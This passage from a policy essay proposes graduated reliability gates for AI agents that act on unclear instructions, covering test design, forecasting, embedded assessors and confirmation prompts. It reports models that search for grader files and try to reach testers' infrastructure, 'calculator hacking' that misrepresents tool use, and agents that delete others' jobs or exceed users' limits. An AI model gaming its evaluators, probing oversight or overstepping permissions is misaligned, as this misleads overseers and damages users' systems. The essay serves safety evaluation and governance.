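Once release depends on a score, developers have a reason to train for it, and a model can learn habits that raise the score without making it more careful. If testers gave credit simply for asking about ambiguous requests, three bad habits would do as well as real judgement. Two additional checks tell them apart:

| What the agent has learned | Two databases fit; credit for asking | Same words, but only one database fits | Engineer names one database in one copy of the case and the other in a second copy |
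|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | Passes | Fails | Fails if it asks again |
| Ask whenever a request says "old" | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Ask, then act on the original guess | Passes | Passes | Fails one copy |
| Ask when the gap is real, then follow the answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If an agent has learned to react to the word "old", a clear control that gives the database's full name won't detect this. Testers also need some controls that keep the wording the same but change the environment. UnderSpecBench keeps the environment fixed and varies the wording, so a model trained on it could learn its stock phrases.

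Testers have to run the check after clarification on both copies, because an agent that ignores the engineer's answer will still be right in one of them. They should also inspect the databases when the agent asks for clarification, in case it has already deleted something.

Models may look for the scoring system. Hobbhahn reports that some searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. Ji and colleagues hide their scoring files from the agent, which is a sensible minimum precaution.

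Testers should also keep many cases private and replace them regularly. If an agent does much better on published cases than on new ones of the same kind, its developer has probably trained it on the test. Only evidence from actual use, not these checks, could reveal a model that handles every variation well when it detects a test but guesses when it doesn't.

### Forecasts checked against real use

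The most direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

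Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had previously provoked bad behaviour. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the actual rate had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the challenging prompts in seven, about what guessing would achieve. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use the rate of such replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

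This result shows that a model can get worse on a hard test while getting better in use. A reliability gate could mislead in the same way, because matched cases with two plausible databases are also difficult prompts that someone has selected. However, the result rests on only thirteen comparisons, which concern forbidden content rather than actions.

Across all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

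The strong correlation also can't show that the grading was right. The same grader produced the forecasts and the later measurements, so if it missed half the failures in both, the two would still agree.

Forecasting is harder for agents because a new model may issue commands that the old one never tried. Running those commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then had another model try to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. That model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected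 from guessing.

A simulator can give a convincing response that omits a crucial fact. For example, if it has no information that a colleague's nightly tests use the older database, the simulated deletion will succeed and nobody will notice the harm.

Outsiders have less data to work with. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. But errors were about 37 times as large for the categories most relevant to agents. Most of the WildChat conversations in their sample had only one or two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work.

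None of these forecasts is reliable for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The method could nevertheless improve tests of ambiguity. Developers often correct a coding agent that has misread them, and the correction shows what they meant. Testers could cut such a session off just before the misreading, see whether a new agent asks or guesses, and check any guess against the developer's correction. Sessions selected because an older agent failed would have the same bias as the challenging prompts, so testers would need a random sample of sessions to estimate a failure rate.

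### The missing link to incidents

None of these studies compares an agent's score on underspecified instructions with how often it causes incidents in use. The categories Sheahan and Carroll list include concealed uncertainty and misrepresenting completed work, but none is named for acting on an unclear request or exceeding the user's limits. UnderSpecBench, AM-Bench and LHAW measure behaviour only in constructed tasks. A gate depends on the untested assumption that agents with better scores will do less damage.

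Rabanser and colleagues cite failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments, including an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot. These cases show that good test results can mislead, but not how often, because incident lists leave out agents that tested well and then worked well in use.

Simply comparing incident rates across companies could also give the wrong answer. A company will probably give a better agent wider permissions, so that agent may cause more damage even if it makes fewer mistakes. Users of a careless agent may learn to write clearer instructions, which would make it look safer than it is.

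A company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning incoming requests to agents with different test scores but the same permissions. It should allow only reversible actions and have people check the results, because agents don't always report their own mistakes. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take roughly 3,700 unclear requests per agent, which a large software company could collect. The company would need more than two agents, because even a worthless test would rank two correctly half the time, but five only once in 120 attempts.

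## Writing the rule: what it covers, what failure leads to and who decides

Nobody has yet shown that agents with better scores on ambiguous instructions cause fewer incidents, so a rule based on those scores should start with penalties that are easy to lift. Withholding an agent's permission to delete databases is much easier to reverse than withholding a whole product. The rule also has to specify which system the developer tests, who judges the result and when a pass expires.

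### Which system to test

A developer could test the bare model, its own product or each customer's system. It would need to test the bare model only once for all customers, but the result might not hold for any of their systems because, as OpenAI notes, the harness can change how a system performs.

The developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the most practical thing to test, because the developer controls both the model and the harness and can fix either after a failure. Testing each customer's system would be more relevant to that customer, but a popular model may run in thousands of systems, and many of the companies that build them have no suitable tests. In 15 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the team had no set of tasks with expected answers. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

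For a bare model, the developer could run the test in a published reference harness and in several that customers often use, then use the worst result. Customers would still need to run a smaller test of their own before giving an agent dangerous permissions.

A pass should also name the kind of work it covers. Princeton University reports that an agent can be reliable at open-ended reasoning and struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a draft scheme for rating agents from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows for this by assessing a product separately on each task, such as booking flights. The product must first show that it can do the task, then that it stays within its intended job. Next it must show that it protects confidential data, remains under the user's control and copes with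 unusual situations, and finally that it resists attack and behaves predictably and consistently. To save effort, MLCommons plans to build the harder tests for a task only after some product has passed the easier ones. A gate could likewise save money by testing whether an agent can safely read data before testing whether it can safely delete it.

### What a failure leads to

Refusing to release an agent protects everyone from its mistakes, but it also prevents people from using it where those mistakes would be harmless. Refusal makes most sense when the developer can't enforce a milder restriction. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights can't control what permissions people later give the model.

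Reduced permissions are a better default, and many companies already use them to manage unreliable agents. In 16 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the agent followed a sequence of tasks its developers had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything. That team also puts an interface between its agents and the production systems, which hides the systems' details and limits what an agent can do to them. Companies often release an agent to their own staff first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are close by.

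Some teams give an agent the same access rights as the person it works for, but this practice offers less protection than it seems to. If an engineer can delete the live database, their agent can too, even though most of its work doesn't require that access.

Requiring confirmation lets the agent do more, but it helps only if someone reads the requests. Publishing the results is the lightest penalty for the developer, and it should accompany every other penalty so that customers can decide what to allow.

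### Who decides

The developer should run the tests, since it has the model first and can fix the problems it finds. It should not be the only judge of the results, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to read a borderline score generously. An outside assessor can check that the developer counted every attempt, tested the version it will sell and scored the runs correctly.

In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors", who work on site with access to some internal material. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or over their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to OpenAI's announcement (quoted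 in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The announced topics centre on subversion, deception and monitoring rather than on unclear instructions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these arrangements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and takes no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and doesn't allow it to publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can say publicly how these limits affected its conclusions. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The published terms don't give Transluce any power to delay a release.

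NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that these arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

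Limited access would hamper a reliability gate less than it hampers a search for subversion. An assessor can check whether an agent deletes the wrong database by running the finished product on private test cases and inspecting the databases afterwards. The assessor would need internal records mainly to count earlier attempts and confirm which version the developer tested.

A lack of influence is harder to work around. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. The paper also proposes involving a government body if the company's own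 governance fails.

A gate can still work if the assessor has no veto. The developer can commit in advance to withhold a permission whenever the assessor finds that the agent missed the pass mark. Only the board could override the result, and it would have to publish its reasons. The assessor would judge only whether the agent met the mark, which is a narrower question than whether the product is safe.

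The commitment should also cover retests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But after a failed reliability test, the developer should have to pass on new cases, and the published report should still include the failure.

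The company that deploys an agent should decide what it may do on the company's own systems, because the company knows which data it could not replace. It can also set a pass mark by contract. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies decide what results they expect before testing a model. In the meantime, it suggests writing acceptable failure rates into prototype agreements. A model would start with limited permissions in low-stakes settings and move gradually to higher stakes, returning to earlier tests if it showed worrying behaviour. These recommendations were written for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, but a software company could use the same terms for wrong deletions. A large buyer could then refuse an agent without waiting for a regulator.

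Regulators are poorly placed to review every release of a coding agent, but they could set a minimum standard for agents that can do irreversible harm to outsiders, such as the customers of a car-rental business. They could also check that developers follow their own rules. An Illinois law would help with these checks. As Charnock and colleagues note, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

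### What reopens the decision

A pass should expire when the tested system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. It warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

For an agent, those assumptions include the model version, the harness, the standing instructions, the tools and the credentials. A new model version calls for a retest even if it is better on average. *Measuring Agents in Production* cites practitioners who said newer models can break agents that worked before, because the prompts and harness depend on the old model's behavior. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones. A new credential can matter as much as a new model, because a misreading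 that was harmless before can now lead the agent to delete a database.

Charnock and colleagues also want serious incidents to prompt a targeted investigation. But a single mistake does not prove that the pass was wrong, because even an agent within its limit will make some. The decision should be reopened if the failure rate in use is clearly above the limit, or if there is a permanent loss that safeguards should have prevented.

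### An infrastructure agent with three permission levels

Suppose a company wants an agent to look after its servers and databases. The developer offers three levels of permission, each with its own pass mark. A failure means the agent violates a boundary on an unclear request or after its objective changes. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Level | What the agent may do | Illustrative limit on failures | Test that supports the limit | Safeguard needed even after a pass |
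|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View settings and logs; draft commands | 5% of runs | 59 runs, no failures | The agent cannot send data outside the company |
| Reversible change | Restart services; resize or disconnect servers | 1% of runs | 628 runs, at most two failures | Someone has tested that each change can be undone |
| Irreversible change | Delete databases and disks | 0.1% of runs | 2,995 runs, no failures | Deletions wait 48 hours; the agent cannot reach the backups |

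These run counts give 95% confidence if the cases are independent. At the read level, the agent would fail if it opened material it could have recognised as off limits, such as a file of passwords. At every level, the agent should also complete at least 90% of clear requests and ask needless questions on no more than 10% of them.

The limits are easier to judge when expressed as numbers of mistakes. If the company makes 20 unclear requests a day for reversible changes, a 1% failure rate means one mistake to undo every five days. If it makes one unclear deletion request each working day, a 0.1% rate means a wrong deletion about every four years. If the 48-hour delay lets the company recover 99 out of 100 wrongly deleted databases, it would permanently lose one about every 400 years. The delay therefore provides much of the protection, and a developer that can't guarantee it should not offer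 the irreversible level.

Even a good agent will sometimes fail the test for irreversible changes by chance. With three levels, such a failure is less disruptive than under an all-or-nothing rule, because the agent keeps its other permissions while the developer prepares another test.

Changes after a pass would trigger the following retests, which are also illustrative:

| What changes | What the developer does |
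|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Runs 59 new cases for reversible changes and 299 for irreversible ones, with no failures |
| Tool or credential | Repeats the full test for each level it affects |
| Harness or model version | Repeats the full test for every level |
| A permanent loss gets past the safeguards | Suspends that kind of action immediately; repeats the full test after a fix |

The short retest would reliably catch only a large deterioration. If new instructions raised the failure rate on deletions to 0.2%, twice the limit, the agent would still have a 55% chance of completing all 299 runs without a failure. A developer that edits its instructions every week should therefore also repeat the full test periodically.

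UnderSpecBench, the benchmark of unclear operations tasks, gives an idea of what such a rule would refuse. It separates tasks on contained systems from those on shared or production systems, where Ji and colleagues treat mistakes as impossible to undo. These groups roughly match the two levels of change. Across all five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5% of the contained runs, and 57.6% of those actions violated a boundary, so about 38% of contained runs included a violation. By the same calculation, about 36% of runs on shared or production systems did.

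| Level | Closest UnderSpecBench result | Illustrative limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | None; the benchmark doesn't score it separately | 5% | Not tested |
| Reversible change | Violations in about 38% of runs | 1% | Refused |
| Irreversible change | Violations in about 36% of runs | 0.1% | Refused |

None of the five combinations comes close to passing. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, violated a boundary in 27% of all runs. At that rate, it would fail about 170 of the 628 runs in the test for reversible changes, which allows two failures. Clearer requests would not be enough for the agents to pass. When the instruction named a unique target, they still violated a boundary in about 23% of runs, although the wording of the action was often vague in those cases.

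Limiting the approval to safer work would not help, because agents exceeded the intended scope in far more than 1% of runs even on tasks such as closing issues. They did so most often on infrastructure and monitoring, the work this company has in mind, although Ji and colleagues call that result a trend rather than a precise estimate.

All five agents would therefore be allowed only to read and draft, and only if they passed the test for that level. Today's best models, which the benchmark did not include, might well qualify for the reversible level.

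### Whether confirmation can replace a pass

A developer whose agent failed could propose that a person approve every change, but Anthropic's evidence on this is discouraging. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

An approval rate alone doesn't measure whether people are paying attention. If 7% of an agent's proposals were bad, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

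The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer protecting a live database. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A command to delete the wrong staging database looks just like one to delete the right one, unless the engineer remembers which is which.

Having people confirm every action is no substitute for passing the test. If they catch 13.6% of violations, confirmation would reduce the lowest violation rate on UnderSpecBench from 27% to about 23%. To reach the 1% limit for reversible changes, they would have to catch more than 96%. Even if they missed only one violation in ten, the failure rate HSE usually assumes for operators responding to a well-designed alarm, 2.7% would remain.

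Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier reviews risky actions and blocks those the user doesn't seem to have authorised. Some of the problems it targets come from unclear instructions. Anthropic describes an employee who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent, asked to "clean up old branches", deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

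The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate on real cases could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a favourable comparison, since it was making auto mode the default.

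With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would reduce the share of runs with boundary violations from 27% to about 4.6%, still well above the limit. For an agent that violated boundaries in 5% of runs, it would reduce the share to about 0.9%, just within the limit. These figures assume that the classifier catches this agent's mistakes as well as it caught the ones Anthropic collected, so a developer should test the agent and classifier together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

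Adding human review to the classifier helped little. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught only six that the classifier had missed, which would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but that review needs a better design than another "approve" button.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that users look harder at a request when it gives them something to evaluate. For a deletion, the harness could list both staging databases with their owners and dates of last use, and make the engineer choose one. The engineer would then supply the missing fact, which makes the prompt a clarification rather than a confirmation.

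The rule should give a confirmation step credit only for the share of mistakes that people catch. A developer could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a bad request, as Anthropic did. The same check should apply to MLCommons' draft ladder, which expects a "controlled" agent to get explicit consent before irreversible actions, because an engineer who has clicked "approve" fifty times that day may no longer be reading the requests. Drafted commands carry some of the same risk, since a tired engineer can paste in a wrong command without reading it.

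### Objections to the rule

A gate would sometimes delay useful agents that people need. If a server fails at three in the morning, an agent with only read access can describe the problem, but someone has to wake up to fix it. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, but frequent interruptions clearly slow work down.

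The tests need not take long, because a developer can run them in parallel. At $6 a run, the full tests for both levels of change would cost about $22,000. Writing enough varied cases takes longer, but that work can start before the model is ready. Customers could start using the agent at the read level in the meantime.

A gate might even speed up adoption. McGregor and colleagues argue that companies have been slow to adopt agents because they can't tell which ones are reliable, and MLCommons predicts that much higher reliability would "both grow markets and protect society". MLCommons has an interest in this argument because it produces benchmarks, but the argument is consistent with practitioners' reports that reliability is their main difficulty. The objection is strongest for reversible changes, where a delay can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. For those changes, a regulator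 should set a looser limit or none.

The first developer to adopt the rule could lose customers to a rival that doesn't restrict its agent. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so developers evidently take this worry seriously. Restricting an agent would hurt a company less than pausing development, because it can still sell the product with fewer permissions, but some customers will want the agent that does everything.

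A shared test would reduce the disadvantage. MLCommons (2025) announced a collaboration to develop an open standard for evaluating agents' reliability, with contributors from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Contributing doesn't oblige any of them to hold back an agent that fails the standard. Large buyers could create that obligation by putting the same pass mark in all their contracts, and a law could extend it to all developers. Until one of these happens, a careful developer can publish its results and challenge its rivals to do the same, but it will still be at some disadvantage.

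**Reliability assessments could take effort away from work on catastrophic risk.** Skilled assessors are scarce, and assessments also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow or displace other work. It would be a mistake for Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI to stop looking for signs of subversion in order to count incidents such as deleted databases.

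Specialists in catastrophic risk wouldn't have to write the reliability tests, because software testers and people who run computer systems are better qualified to do it. A program can score most of the results. The developer can include the gate in its ordinary product review and give it separate staff and budget. The two kinds of work partly overlap, because restricted credentials and independent backups limit the damage whether an agent is careless or malicious. Brundage and colleagues think safety auditors should cover both, and include errors from "pursuing the wrong goal or having an unreliable performance profile" among their four categories of risk. But if a company had to choose, it should put catastrophic risk first.

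The objection that a pass could give **false assurance** is hard to answer fully. A customer who reads that an agent has passed may stop keeping separate backups, and could end up worse off than with an agent it distrusted. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

The rule can limit the harm by requiring the delay and the protected backups even after a pass, so the customer never depends on the score alone. It can also require the developer to publish a plain count of failures and runs instead of a certificate or badge. Some customers will still conclude that the system is safe, which is a reason to begin with the permissions that matter most and compare the results with incidents before extending the rule.

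**The deployer's responsibility.** The PocketOS deletion depended on a stray access token and a hosting service that deleted data immediately, neither of which was part of the model. Deploying companies choose the credentials, keep the backups and know how much damage a mistake could do, so it may seem unfair to hold the developer responsible.

Pass marks also need local judgement. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a health-sector group, presents its benchmark values as reference points for organisations to adjust to their own setting, rather than as universal limits. A hospital, for example, should be able to set a different limit on lost files from a games studio.

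But a deploying company can't retrain the model, and a small one can't afford thousands of test runs. Customers would also waste effort if each had to discover separately that an agent takes "old" to mean "created first". The developer should therefore test the agent, publish the failures, and supply the test cases and safeguards in a form that customers can use. The deploying company should check the agent on its own systems and decide which permissions to grant. If it grants permissions that the published results don't support, it is largely responsible for the consequences.
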